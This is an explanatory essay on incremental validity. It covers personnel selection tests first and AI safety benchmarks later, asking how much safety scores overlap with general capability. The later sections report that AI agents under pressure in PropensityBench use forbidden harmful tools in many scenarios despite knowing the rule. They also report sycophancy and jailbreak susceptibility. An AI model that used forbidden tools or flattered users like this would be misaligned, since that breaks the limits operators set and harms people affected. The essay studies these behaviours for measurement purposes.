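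Ability alone predicted technical skill in a soldier's own job with an R of .63, and adding temperament did not improve the prediction. For effort and leadership, temperament raised R from .31 to .42. It raised R from .16 to .35 for personal discipline, which included staying out of trouble, and from .20 to .41 for physical fitness and military bearing. Temperament added more for the outcomes that ability predicted less well. A single figure for how much temperament adds to the prediction of "job performance" averages over these differences, and its size will depend on how much weight supervisors give to technical skill in their ratings.

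The soldiers were already serving when they filled in the questionnaire, and no job depended on their answers. Applicants have more reason to present themselves well, so the gains might be smaller in real hiring.

Avis, Kudisch and Fortunato (2002), in *Examining the Incremental Validity and Adverse Impact of Cognitive Ability and Conscientiousness*, used records from a large home improvement company and found that adding conscientiousness to ability improved predictions of several kinds of performance. The gains were largest for contextual performance, which means helping the workplace run well in ways that go beyond the job's core tasks, and for related qualities such as customer service and dealing with others. The Army's results also showed that disposition adds something to ability. But neither study used an integrity test, so neither confirms the combined validity of .65.

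Avis and colleagues also examined adverse impact, which occurs when a selection method leads an employer to hire a smaller share of minority applicants than of other applicants. Ones and colleagues had predicted from separate studies that adding an integrity test to an ability test would reduce adverse impact. Black applicants average about one standard deviation below white applicants on ability tests, but there is no such difference on integrity tests. Ones and colleagues calculated that an employer hiring everyone who scored above the white average would hire 15.9% of Black applicants using an ability test alone and 25.1% using both tests with equal weights.

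At the home improvement company, adding conscientiousness to ability did not reduce the adverse impact. This doesn't refute the prediction, because conscientiousness tests are not integrity tests, but it does show the risk of relying on a benefit that researchers have only calculated. The prediction also depends on equal weights. The weights that best predict performance favour ability (.51 to .41 in Schmidt and Hunter's table), which would preserve more of the difference between the groups.

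Conscientiousness is a broad trait, and a single score may hide useful differences. Of two employees with the same score, one might be ambitious but disorganised and the other punctual but without much drive. Dudley, Orvis and colleagues (2006), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Conscientiousness in the Prediction of Job Performance*, examined whether narrower traits such as achievement, dependability, order and cautiousness predict performance better than the overall score does. Defenders of the overall score argued that it maximises validity even for specific criteria. Their opponents argued that specific conduct calls for a specific measure, so a shop worried about absence would do better to measure dependability than ambition.

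Dudley and colleagues found that the narrow traits improved prediction beyond the overall conscientiousness score, by an amount that varied with the criterion and the occupation. An employer that uses only the overall score may therefore be missing some of what disposition could contribute. However, the baseline in these comparisons was overall conscientiousness, not mental ability, so they don't show how much of that improvement would remain if the employer also had an ability score.

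## Why the size of the human increment is disputed

Schmidt and Hunter's gain of .14 from adding an integrity test to an ability test assumes a validity of .41 for the integrity test, .51 for the ability test, and no correlation between the two. Other researchers have since lowered both validity estimates, and work on faking gives some reason to doubt that the correlation is zero, at least for conscientiousness. Lowering the validity of integrity tests reduces the gain, but lowering the validity of ability tests increases it, because the same increase in R² raises R more when R starts lower.

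### The validity of integrity tests

Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, did a new meta-analysis with stricter entry rules, limited to studies that met professional standards for validating tests and compared integrity scores with the behaviour of individual workers. That left 104 studies with 134 separate samples. The average correlation with job performance was .12, or .15 after correction for unreliable performance measures. A rough correction for range restriction raised it to .18. If ability has a validity of .51, an integrity test with a validity of .18 adds .03 to R.

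The increment for training also nearly disappears. Van Iddekinge and colleagues estimated the validity of integrity tests for training performance at .16, whereas Schmidt and Hunter had used .38. The lower estimate cuts the gain over ability from .12 to .02.

For counterproductive work behaviour the average validity was .32, but it depended heavily on the source of the evidence: .42 when workers reported their own misconduct, .11 when other people reported it and .15 when it came from employee records. If, as before, ability correlates .20 with good conduct and zero with the integrity test, adding the test raises R from .20 to .47 when the criterion is self-reported misconduct, but only to .25 when it is the company's records. As with the older studies of admissions and records, the true value is probably somewhere between.

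Studies by test publishers had an average validity of .27 for job performance, compared with .12 for studies by other researchers.

The paper drew replies in the same journal. In *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012) criticised the analysis and objected that Van Iddekinge's team had used only part of the available data and had included scales that were not integrity tests. Test publishers complained of coding errors, debatable corrections and the exclusion of studies that covered whole work units or tracked misconduct over time. Van Iddekinge's team answered that the disputed decisions had little or no effect on the results.

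The complaint about mislabelled scales is the most serious, since irrelevant scales would lower the average. Leaving out studies of whole work units is easier to defend, because the calculation requires the correlation between individual applicants' scores and their later conduct. A fall in a shop's losses after it starts testing may be good evidence that testing works, but it doesn't provide that correlation.

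Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, tried but failed to explain why the two meta-analyses disagreed. They thought the rules for including studies, the statistical corrections and chance were each unlikely explanations. They couldn't go further because neither meta-analysis listed its studies in enough detail for an outsider to check.

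The disagreement persists even when the comparison is as fair as possible. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues took from each meta-analysis only the studies that had tested applicants and measured their performance later. Ones and colleagues had 23 of these and Van Iddekinge's team had 24, with about 7,000 people in each set. The raw correlations were .25 and .11, which rose to .44 and .18 after corrections. (The .44 is higher than the familiar .41 because Sackett and colleagues thought the original correction for range restriction was slightly too small.) They had no way to choose between the two estimates, so they averaged them and got .31. This figure is best treated as a compromise, since no meta-analysis has found a validity of .31.

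### How a range restriction correction works

The dispute over ability tests is mostly about the statistical correction for range restriction. Suppose an employer gives an ability test to a large group of applicants, whose scores have a standard deviation of 15, and hires the top half. Among the people hired, the standard deviation is only about 9. If the test's validity is .50 among all applicants, it will be only about .33 among those hired, because that group excludes the low scorers, who would have tended to perform worse.

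To undo this, the analyst divides the applicants' standard deviation by that of the people hired. This ratio, U, is 15/9, or 1.67. If r is the correlation among the people hired, then

Corrected validity = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

With r at .33 and U at 1.67, the formula gives .50 again.

Suppose a second employer hires the top half of applicants on an interview that correlates .50 with the ability test, and gives the test to its staff only later, for research. The interview has screened out only a few low scorers, so the standard deviation among staff is about 13.8. If the interview predicts performance only through ability, the test's validity among staff is .47, close to the true .50. An analyst who didn't know the applicants' standard deviation and borrowed the first employer's U of 1.67 would overcorrect .47 to .66.

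Sackett and colleagues argued that researchers had been making the second kind of mistake for decades. A meta-analyst can calculate U only from predictive studies, which test applicants and measure their performance later. But about 80% of studies are concurrent, meaning they test current employees and measure performance at about the same time. Those employees almost never got their jobs through the test under study. The highest correlation Sackett and colleagues could find between two different kinds of selection method was about .50. At that level, the standard deviation rarely falls by more than 10%, even when employers are quite selective.

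One of their examples is a European meta-analysis of 120 studies of ability tests. The researchers had estimates of U for only 20 studies and applied the average of those, 1.61, to all 120, although 78% had tested current employees. Together with the correction for unreliable ratings, this raised the average validity from .29 to .62. The researchers had inferred about half of the estimates of U from hiring rates rather than test scores, as if employers had chosen people on the test alone. Sackett and colleagues use data from 174 American colleges to show how far off this can be. The colleges made offers to 62% of applicants on average, which would imply a U of 1.54 if they had looked only at SAT scores, but the actual U was 1.2.

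The .51 for ability tests has a different flaw. John Hunter, who first calculated it, had no applicant data, so he pooled workers from many different jobs and used the spread of their scores in place of the spread among applicants to each job. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised the raw correlation from .28 to .36, and correcting for range restriction, with a U of 1.5, raised it to .51. Sackett and colleagues calculated that U could be that high only if nearly all these employers had been extremely selective and had hired people using something very close to another ability test. A later set of 264 similar studies had a U of 1.06.

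They therefore dropped the correction. They also included jobs of all levels, added the later studies and two European meta-analyses, and arrived at .31.

The validity of ability tests may be lower still for modern jobs. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability (2023)* covers 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and estimates it at .22. The raw correlation also fell, from about .24 in the older studies to .16, so the decline appears even without corrections for range restriction. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) discusses an early version of this work. One suggested explanation is that manufacturing has shrunk and teamwork has grown, so supervisors now give more weight to qualities that depend less on ability.

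### Objections to the lower figure for ability

In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) identified conditions in which range restriction matters even in studies of current employees. In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) went further and called the advice to leave such studies uncorrected sweeping and poorly supported. Studies of current employees have no applicant data by design, so requiring such data before correcting amounts to assuming that there was no restriction. They would rather estimate the spread of applicants' scores from national norms, reduced by about 10% because people who apply for the same job resemble each other.

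They also cite large reviews from the 1980s in which predictive and concurrent studies produced similar raw correlations. If restriction were much worse in predictive studies, their correlations should be lower. This is a reasonable point, but similar correlations could equally mean that restriction was mild in both designs or severe in both.

Their most relevant objection for incremental validity is that hiring narrows the range of ability scores more than the range of personality scores. Among people already hired, the standard deviation is typically about 70% of its unrestricted value for ability tests and about 90% for personality tests. Leaving both uncorrected would therefore understate the validity of ability tests more than that of personality tests.

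With the 70% ratio, the formula above raises the .31 for ability to .42. The more elaborate formula for people hired by some other method gives a little more, but still less than .51. The same adjustment would raise the .22 from recent studies only to about .31.

In *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, Kulikowski (2023) argued that employers select on ability even when they don't test for it. Qualifications and interviews both favour able people, and people tend to move into jobs that suit their ability. But some of this happens before anybody applies, so it narrows the range of ability among applicants as well as staff. Interviews narrow the range among staff further, but interview scores correlate only about .30 to .38 with ability in Schmidt and Hunter's table.

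Kulikowski also thought it unfair to compare a figure for jobs of medium complexity (.51) with a figure for all jobs (.31). He is right that the two figures cover different sets of jobs, but this explains little of the drop. Without the correction for range restriction, Hunter's studies give .36 for medium-complexity jobs and .32 for all jobs.

In reply to Oh, Le and Roth, Sackett and colleagues agreed that range restriction can be serious among current employees. But they said this would require a hiring method that correlated above .70 with the test and an employer that hired no more than a tenth of applicants, and they found it implausible that the average study met those conditions. When they assumed an extreme case, with a correlation of .50 and only 5% of applicants hired, the correction raised the validity of ability tests to no more than .34. They do support correcting for range restriction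 when the necessary data exist.

Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, raised the opposite objection, that using corrected validities for selection at all is dubious. But an employer wants to know how well a test will work on applicants, and uncorrected correlations among current staff don't show that either. Sackett and colleagues make a good case against the .51. Their .31 is less secure because they treat an unknown amount of range restriction as zero, and they describe it as a conservative estimate.

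### The recalculated increment

The table below repeats the two-predictor calculation with the revised validities and the same assumption that the disposition test is uncorrelated with ability. The last column gives the disposition test's share of the variance that the two tests predict together.

| Disposition test and figures used | Validity of ability | Validity of disposition test | R with both | Gain in R | Disposition test's share |
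|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity, 1998 figures | .51 | .41 | .65 | .14 | 39% |
| Integrity, only its own validity revised | .51 | .31 | .60 | .09 | 27% |
| Integrity, only ability revised | .31 | .41 | .51 | .20 | 64% |
| Integrity, both revised | .31 | .31 | .44 | .13 | 50% |
| Integrity, with recent ability data | .22 | .31 | .38 | .16 | 67% |
| Conscientiousness, 1998 figures | .51 | .31 | .60 | .09 | 27% |
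| Conscientiousness, both revised | .31 | .19 | .36 | .05 | 27% |
| Conscientiousness, with recent ability data | .22 | .19 | .29 | .07 | 43% |

With both validities revised, R for ability and integrity together falls from .65 to .44, but the gain in R from adding the integrity test hardly changes. For the employer in the earlier example, who hires the top half of applicants for $40,000 jobs, the test would be worth about $1,600 per hire per year instead of $1,800. The variance the test predicts falls from 17% to 10%, but its share of the total predicted variance rises from 39% to 50% because ability's contribution shrinks even more.

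The validity of conscientiousness fell by almost the same proportion as that of ability, so its share stayed at 27% and its gain dropped to .05. Questionnaires that ask how people behave at work, rather than in general, have higher validity. Sackett and colleagues put it at .25 for conscientiousness, which would mean a gain of .09.

The .13 gain for integrity is close to the original .14 partly by luck. When an ability test has a validity of .31, adding an integrity test gains .23 if the integrity test's validity is .44, as Ones and colleagues estimate, but .05 if it is .18, as Van Iddekinge and colleagues estimate. This disagreement affects the gain more than the whole dispute over ability does. With the validity of integrity tests held at .31, lowering the validity of ability tests from .51 to .22 raises the gain only from .09 to .16.

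The comparison between the two tests is also slightly uneven, because the .31 for integrity is corrected for range restriction and the .31 for ability is not. Sackett and colleagues corrected only the integrity figure because the integrity studies had tested applicants and there were real data on the restriction. If neither figure were corrected, integrity would have a validity of about .25 and would add .09. If ability were also corrected, to the .42 that the ratio from Oh and colleagues suggests, integrity at .31 would add .10.

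Employers often use more than two methods. *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, by Berry, Lievens and colleagues, combines revised validities with estimates of how six methods correlate with one another. The six are ability tests, integrity tests, conscientiousness tests, structured interviews, biodata (questionnaires about a person's past) and situational judgement tests, which ask how to handle problems at work. Sackett and colleagues reported some of its results in 2023. Replacing the older validities with the revised ones lowered the best weight for ability from .40 to .23 and raised the weight for integrity from .16 to .28. Dropping ability from the six methods lowers R from .66 to .46 with the older validities, but only from .61 to .56 with the revised ones.

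So the six methods together lose much less validity than ability and integrity do as a pair, mainly because interviews and biodata remain good predictors. The shift in weight towards integrity agrees with the simpler calculation. The weight for conscientiousness, however, went from .09 to −.04, so a conscientiousness test adds almost nothing once an employer has the other five scores. That makes sense if integrity tests already measure most of conscientiousness. Berry and colleagues concluded that leaving out ability tests generally sacrifices little or no validity and substantially reduces adverse impact. But their matrix relies on the same disputed validities, so it can't show which of them are right.

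### Applicants and current employees

Applicants have more reason to fake than current employees do. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) compared applicants with non-applicants in 33 studies and found that applicants scored .45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness. Exaggeration would leave the ranking and the validity unchanged if everyone exaggerated by the same amount, but some people exaggerate more than others. Employers hire from the top of the list, where the exaggerators are concentrated. Watrin, Weihrauch and Wilhelm (2022), in *The criterion-related validity of conscientiousness in personnel selection*, point out that if three of 100 applicants fake their way to the top and there are three vacancies, every person hired has a faked score.

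Watrin and colleagues searched 40 years of journal articles for studies of conscientiousness and supervisors' ratings of performance. Only about 12% had tested real applicants and measured performance later. The average raw correlation was .18 for current employees and .14 for applicants, and the difference was not statistically significant. But with only ten applicant samples, the 95% confidence interval for the applicant average ran from .08 to .20, so they could easily have missed a substantial loss of validity.

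A newer meta-analysis by Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, did find a loss of validity. It used 80 pairs of matched samples, in which one group answered honestly and the other had a motive to fake. In 25 pairs the motivated group were real applicants, and in the other 55 they were people whom researchers had told to fake. Across five broad personality traits, validity was .05 to .08 lower in the motivated groups, and the drop was largest for conscientiousness and emotional stability. Validity in the motivated groups was between 64% and 72% of that in the honest groups. The loss also appeared among real applicants, and when the criterion was a manager's rating.

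Matching makes this better evidence than a comparison of unrelated studies, where jobs and questionnaires differ as well as motives. *Comparing applicants and incumbents*, which matched applicants and employees by occupation in four samples, similarly found that applicants had higher scores and lower validities. If applicants' conscientiousness scores kept only 64% of their validity, that validity would fall from .19 to .12, and the gain over ability would fall from .05 to .02.

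The evidence for integrity tests is less consistent. Ones and colleagues found higher validity among applicants than among employees in studies that measured performance later. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found slightly lower validity among applicants (.15) than among employees (.20), but the difference was not significant.

Faking could also reduce the increment without reducing validity. Watrin and colleagues cite evidence that more intelligent people are better at faking because they work out what an employer wants faster. They also cite evidence that conscientiousness and ability scores are more strongly correlated when people fake. A faked conscientiousness score may then predict performance partly because it reflects ability, which the employer has already measured. If the correlation between the two scores rose from zero to .20 and both validities stayed the same, the gain from conscientiousness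 would fall from .05 to .03.

To measure this directly, researchers would need to give both tests to real applicants and then follow the people hired. None of the applicant studies that Watrin and colleagues found had done so.

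## How closely safety benchmarks track general capability

AI researchers can easily get both a disposition score and a capability score for the same model by running it on a safety benchmark and a mathematics benchmark. But most of their studies lack a criterion, which here would be data on how the models behave elsewhere. They correlate safety scores with capability scores, which gives the overlap between the two predictors (X in the formula for the gain in R²). That overlap alone doesn't settle how much a safety benchmark adds to a capability score in predicting behavior.

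### Building a capability score

Ren and colleagues used the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, reading and mathematics. They standardised the results on each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not dominate. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 standardised results that varies most across models. A model's capability score is its value on this sum, which is called the first principal component.

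The first component captured 71% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks among chat models and 78% among 27 base models, which developers have trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions or refuse requests. Both figures are high because scores on the benchmarks are strongly correlated. The correlations averaged .675 among chat models, and if all 66 pairs had that correlation, the first component would have captured (1 + 11 × .675) / 12, or 70%, of the variance.

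If all 12 benchmarks had equal weights, a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would have a capability score of about 3.5. The highest score in the panel was 4.85, for Mixtral 8x22B, and the lowest was −7.56, for a version of Qwen 1.5 with half a billion parameters. The scores can only be used to compare models within the panel. To add GPT-4o, Ren and colleagues had to leave out two benchmarks and recalculate every model's score.

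The last step is to rank the models on capability and on a safety benchmark, and correlate the ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the rank correlation is .80. Ren and colleagues first reversed some safety scores so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They treated correlations below .40 as low. For comparison, they cited a correlation of .815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams.

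### Compute, human votes and a common scale

Researchers can also summarise capability by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Where no figure was public, Ren and colleagues estimated it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). By this formula, a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would need about 8 × 10²² operations. Among base models, compute had a rank correlation of .965 with the capability score. Using compute avoids the need to choose capability benchmarks, but many companies keep the necessary figures secret, and compute alone doesn't reflect improvements in data or training methods.

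General capability can also be measured by human votes. On LMArena, formerly LMSYS Chatbot Arena, users question two anonymous models and vote for the better reply, and the site converts the votes into chess-style ratings. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) uses these ratings as its measure of general capability. Ren and colleagues instead include the leaderboard among their safety benchmarks, as a test of alignment with human preferences, and found a correlation of .62 with their capability score. This correlation suggests that LMArena is a fairly rough measure of capability, since the two rankings share only about 39% of their variance.

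Models from different years have often been tested on different benchmarks, because a benchmark can't distinguish the best models once they all score near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes a way to compare these models on one scale. It estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, much as item response theory does for people and exam questions. Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one, and model B, tested only on the hard one, scores 70%. The shared benchmark is enough to rank B above A and predict that B would do very well on the easy one. On the resulting scale, capability has risen roughly linearly over time, although the method uses no information about dates or compute.

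A common capability scale could let studies of incremental validity include more models. But like a principal component, it reduces capability to a single number. Two models with the same number may still differ in specific abilities, such as reading long documents, and a safety benchmark full of long documents would then appear to measure something beyond capability.

### The 2024 correlations

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were strongly correlated with general capability or compute. They warned that this could lead to "safetywashing", which means presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety. The table gives some of their results for chat models. Their paper prints correlations as percentages, so .82 here is 82% there. The last column gives the squared correlation, which is the share of the variance in one ranking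 that the other accounts for.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability score | Variance shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | .82 | 68% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | It rejects common misconceptions | .81 | 66% |
| MT-Bench | Its answers are the kind people prefer | .79 | 62% |
| BBQ, when the passage gives the answer | It does not let a stereotype override the passage | .77 | 59% |
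| RuLES, adversarial part | It keeps to a rule when a user tries to talk it out of doing so | .16 | 3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get round its refusals | −.31 | 10% |
| BBQ, when the passage doesn't give the answer | It does not guess from a stereotype | −.37 | 14% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids doing harm in text adventure games | −.50 | 25% |
| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −.67 | 45% |
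| WMDP, average of three subjects | It lacks knowledge useful for making weapons or hacking | −.85 | 72% |

ETHICS is not part of the capability score, but it correlates with the score about as strongly as a typical component does, and more strongly than the MATH benchmark. The 12 benchmarks that make up the score correlated .83 with it on average, and MATH correlated only .62.

Some of that closeness comes from averaging. The five parts of ETHICS had correlations with capability ranging from .39 (deontology, which concerns duties and rules) to .75 (utilitarianism), with an average of .61. Averaging many items cancels some of the noise and some of what is peculiar to each part, so the total reflects more of what the parts share, which here seems to be largely capability.

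The large negative correlations also show overlap with general capability. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and its correlation is negative only because Ren and colleagues counted wrong answers as safe. Without that reversal it would be .85, close to the .90 for MedQA, a test of medical knowledge that forms part of the capability score. Sycophancy's correlation of −.67 is as strong as the typical correlation between two capability benchmarks, so a developer could make a fair guess at a model's sycophancy rank from its capability score alone.

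Ren and colleagues interpreted the signs of the correlations differently because they were asking whether a benchmark could be used for safetywashing. They judged that WMDP carries little risk of this, since a company can't advertise a larger model as safer on a benchmark where larger models do worse.

"Safetywashing" suggests that benchmarks of moral knowledge, such as ETHICS, may track capability more than benchmarks of what models tend to do, such as MACHIAVELLI. It also warns against trusting this distinction without data. Sycophancy scores support the warning, because they are supposed to measure a tendency but still share 45% of their variance with capability. This may be partly because a model has to work out a user's opinion before it can repeat it.

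Benchmarks with similar aims can also correlate with capability in opposite directions. Researchers use "adversarial robustness", or resistance to inputs designed to cause mistakes, to describe what both jailbreaks and older collections of trick questions test. Scores on ANLI, a set of reading questions chosen because they fooled the best models of the time, correlated .82 with capability, while resistance to human-written jailbreaks correlated −.31. Ren and colleagues think that ANLI may once have measured something distinct but that for newer models it is largely another capability test. They found the same contrast among image classifiers. Accuracy on photographs chosen because they are hard to classify correlated .98 with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to deliberately altered images correlated −.42.

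The smaller correlations are imprecise. With 26 independent models, a correlation of −.31 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −.62 to .09, and these models were not independent, since eight were different sizes of Qwen 1.5. Rank correlations also ignore the size of the differences between models. MACHIAVELLI scores hardly varied, so the benchmark's correlation of −.50 reflects the ordering of models that behaved similarly.

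### How a scoring rule can bring capability in

A test meant to measure something else can end up measuring capability because of how it is scored. The clearest case is calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model that is 70% confident in each of 100 answers gets about 70 of them right.

Ren and colleagues compared two ways of scoring it. Calibration error is the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a model gives and what turns out to be true. For both, lower is better. If a model is right a share p of the time when its confidence is c, the Brier score for a right-or-wrong outcome splits into two parts:

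Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

The first part is the square of the calibration error. The second part, called refinement, doesn't directly involve the model's confidence, and it shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%.

Suppose model A answers 60% of questions correctly and always says it is 60% confident. Its calibration is perfect, but its refinement term is .60 × .40, so its Brier score is .24. Model B answers 90% correctly and always says it is 99% confident. It is overconfident by 9 percentage points, but its Brier score is .0081 + .09, or about .10, which is much lower, and therefore better, than A's. Model B would have to lower its stated confidence to about 51%, 39 points below its accuracy, to score as badly as A.

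The same thing happened with real models. Ren and colleagues scored chat models on MMLU, reversing the Brier score and calibration error so that higher meant better calibrated. The Brier score correlated .955 with the models' accuracy, and calibration error correlated .201. Researchers can reasonably use the Brier score to compare two calibration methods on one model, since accuracy stays about the same, but when they compare different models, it mostly ranks them by accuracy.

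Calibration error also correlates somewhat with capability. Its correlation with accuracy was .39 on MedQA and .48 on PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects. The PIQA figure is above Ren and colleagues' limit for a low correlation. After they adjusted each model's confidence with a standard correction, the correlations fell to between −.08 and .31.

In one version of TruthfulQA, models write their own answers, and another language model judges whether each is true and whether it is informative. Among chat models, the share of true answers correlated .33 with capability. A model can do well on that measure by replying "I have no comment" to everything, so many researchers prefer to multiply truthfulness by informativeness. Multiplying the two raised the correlation with capability to .73, presumably because a model needs knowledge to be both truthful and informative. Among base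 models, however, it lowered the correlation from .75 to .50.

BBQ, the social bias benchmark, has the same problem. In half of its questions, such as the one about the man and woman at the gym, the passage doesn't contain the answer. In the other half it does, so a model mostly needs to read the passage properly. BBQ includes this second half for comparison, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported scores on it as a safety result for its Gemma models.

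### Whether safety benchmarks agree with one another

If safety benchmarks measured dispositions, benchmarks with the same label should rank models similarly, and more similarly than benchmarks of unrelated things do. Desai and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with a newer and broader panel of models that included Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V4-flash and small open models. Of their 56 benchmarks, 17 had capability labels, such as reasoning or knowledge, and 39 had safety labels, such as refusal, bias or privacy. They dropped four benchmarks on which the top models' scores were too close together and four on which the rankings depended on the format of the models' answers.

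Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated weakly. The average correlation between benchmarks sharing a label was .29 lower for safety than for capability. For refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising harmful text), many pairs had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the benchmarks are badly constructed, since a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated problems. But a developer testing a model for bias can get different results depending on the benchmark.

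By contrast, capability benchmarks with different labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, agreed about as well as those with the same label. Summarisation was the only exception. This is consistent with a single strong capability factor like the one Ren and colleagues extracted.

Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks that had other safety labels. The difference was small. The average absolute correlation was only .04 higher with capability, and Desai and colleagues give no confidence interval for that gap. The gap was .04 among models released before October 2024 and .06 among later ones, so it is at least not confined to older models.

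Their analysis of individual questions gives somewhat stronger evidence. They took pairs of benchmarks, hid a fifth of the models' answers, and predicted whether the hidden answers were right, first assuming that each model had a single ability covering both benchmarks and then assuming a separate ability for each. The second ability helped very little when both were capability benchmarks, raising AUROC by .012. The gain was also .012 when an ethics benchmark was paired with a capability benchmark, and .016 when a benchmark of unsafe behaviour, a group that includes WMDP, was paired with one. For two safety benchmarks with the same label, it was .032. On this evidence, an ethics benchmark has more in common with a capability benchmark than two safety benchmarks with the same label typically have with each other.

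Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks were the exceptions. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for declining harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks reward it for answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. The two had an average correlation of −.42, and allowing separate abilities improved predictions by .062, more than for any other pair of labels. A general readiness to refuse would explain this, since it raises one score and lowers the other. The correlation was −.48 when a different language model graded four of the benchmarks, so it doesn't depend on one grader. This is the study's best evidence for a disposition that several benchmarks measure.

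BBQ accuracy was closer to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks, by .12 among the older models and .18 among the newer ones. Desai and colleagues used an accuracy score that averages the two halves of BBQ, so some of this closeness may come from the half in which the passage states the answer.

A fairness test from the DecodingTrust collection was also more closely related to knowledge benchmarks than to bias benchmarks, by .14. Models use facts about a person, including race and gender, to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000, and they lose points if their predictions differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of real income differences may therefore get a worse fairness score, and the test did correlate negatively with the knowledge benchmarks.

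### A benchmark of choices under pressure

Sehwag and colleagues designed 979 scenarios to try to separate disposition from capability. In each, an AI agent has a task and two tools for completing it, one safe and one harmful. The agent is told that both tools would work, that the harmful one is forbidden, and what damage it would do. The safe tool then fails every time and returns an error message about a fault in the underlying system. Meanwhile, the agent receives up to 12 messages that put increasing pressure on it, for example about a deadline or the company's losses. The propensity score is the share of scenarios in which the agent ever uses the harmful tool.

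Across 12 models, the average propensity score was 19% without pressure and 47% with it. Under pressure, scores ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Propensity correlated with LMArena rating at about .10, and Sehwag and colleagues concluded that capability is largely decoupled from propensity. Their text and chart caption are inconsistent about whether the more capable models were slightly safer or slightly less safe.

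A correlation of .10 is so weak that its direction hardly matters, but it comes from only 12 models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −.50 to .64, which includes a correlation as strong as the one between LMArena ratings and Ren and colleagues' capability score. LMArena is also a rough measure of capability, which would tend to hide a real relationship.

Differences between developers may also hide a relationship between capability and safety. The four OpenAI models used the harmful tool in an average of 26% of scenarios and the three Google models in 75%, though both groups included some of the most capable models of their time. Within some families, the more capable model was safer. Llama 3.1 70B used the harmful tool in 55% of scenarios and Llama 3.1 8B in 67%, and o3 used it far less often than the older GPT-4o (46%). But Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the smaller Gemini 2.5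 Flash (68%). These results are consistent with a large effect of how each company trains its models, but the effect of capability remains uncertain.

Knowledge of the rules did not explain the differences in conduct. When Sehwag and colleagues asked whether the harmful tool was allowed, models said no in more than 99% of scenarios, yet the rate at which the 12 models used it ranged from 10.5% to 79%. A quiz about the rules would have given them all nearly the same score, which is a good reason to doubt that a benchmark like ETHICS can stand in for a test of conduct, even if both are labeled "safety".

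The propensity score may still partly reflect capability. The safe tool requires the agent to collect information first, while the harmful tool needs no input, so a weak agent may find the harmful one easier to use. Models were also sensitive to tool names. Sehwag and colleagues renamed a tool for forcing higher access privileges so that it seemed only to enable direct access to logs, without changing its function or the warnings. Across all scenarios, such renaming raised o4-mini's score from 16% to 59%. An agent that relies on alarming names to avoid harmful tools may be careless about harm, or it may have failed to understand that the warning applied to the tool.

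### What a correlation across models can show

Newer models have often been more capable and had more safety training. If capability and amount of safety training each correlate .90 with release date and are otherwise unrelated, they will correlate .81 with each other, which matches TruthfulQA's correlation with capability. A benchmark that measured only the amount of safety training would then look like a capability test across the panel of models.

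This explanation doesn't work for most of Ren and colleagues' highest correlations, because they found similar ones in base models, which have had little or no safety training. Among base models the correlation was .70 for both ETHICS and TruthfulQA, −.66 for sycophancy and −.91 for WMDP. Their set of chat models also included many that differed mainly in size, such as the eight versions of Qwen 1.5, and size can vary without any change in safety training.

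For jailbreaks, however, training clearly matters. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks correlated −.79 with capability among base models but −.31 among chat models. A plausible reason is that more capable base models are better at doing whatever the prompt asks. Once developers train models to refuse, resistance also depends on how much effort each developer put into that training. Both groups were tested with the same harmful requests and scoring rule, so the correlation depends on which models are included as well as on the benchmark. Someone could make a benchmark look independent of capability by including a few small models with heavy safety training.

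WMDP may be changing in the same way. Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions they used. A low score used to mean that a model knew little about weapons, but a knowledgeable model can now also score low because it is disposed to refuse. If the most capable models refuse most often, the correlation between WMDP and capability will weaken even if the questions stay the same.

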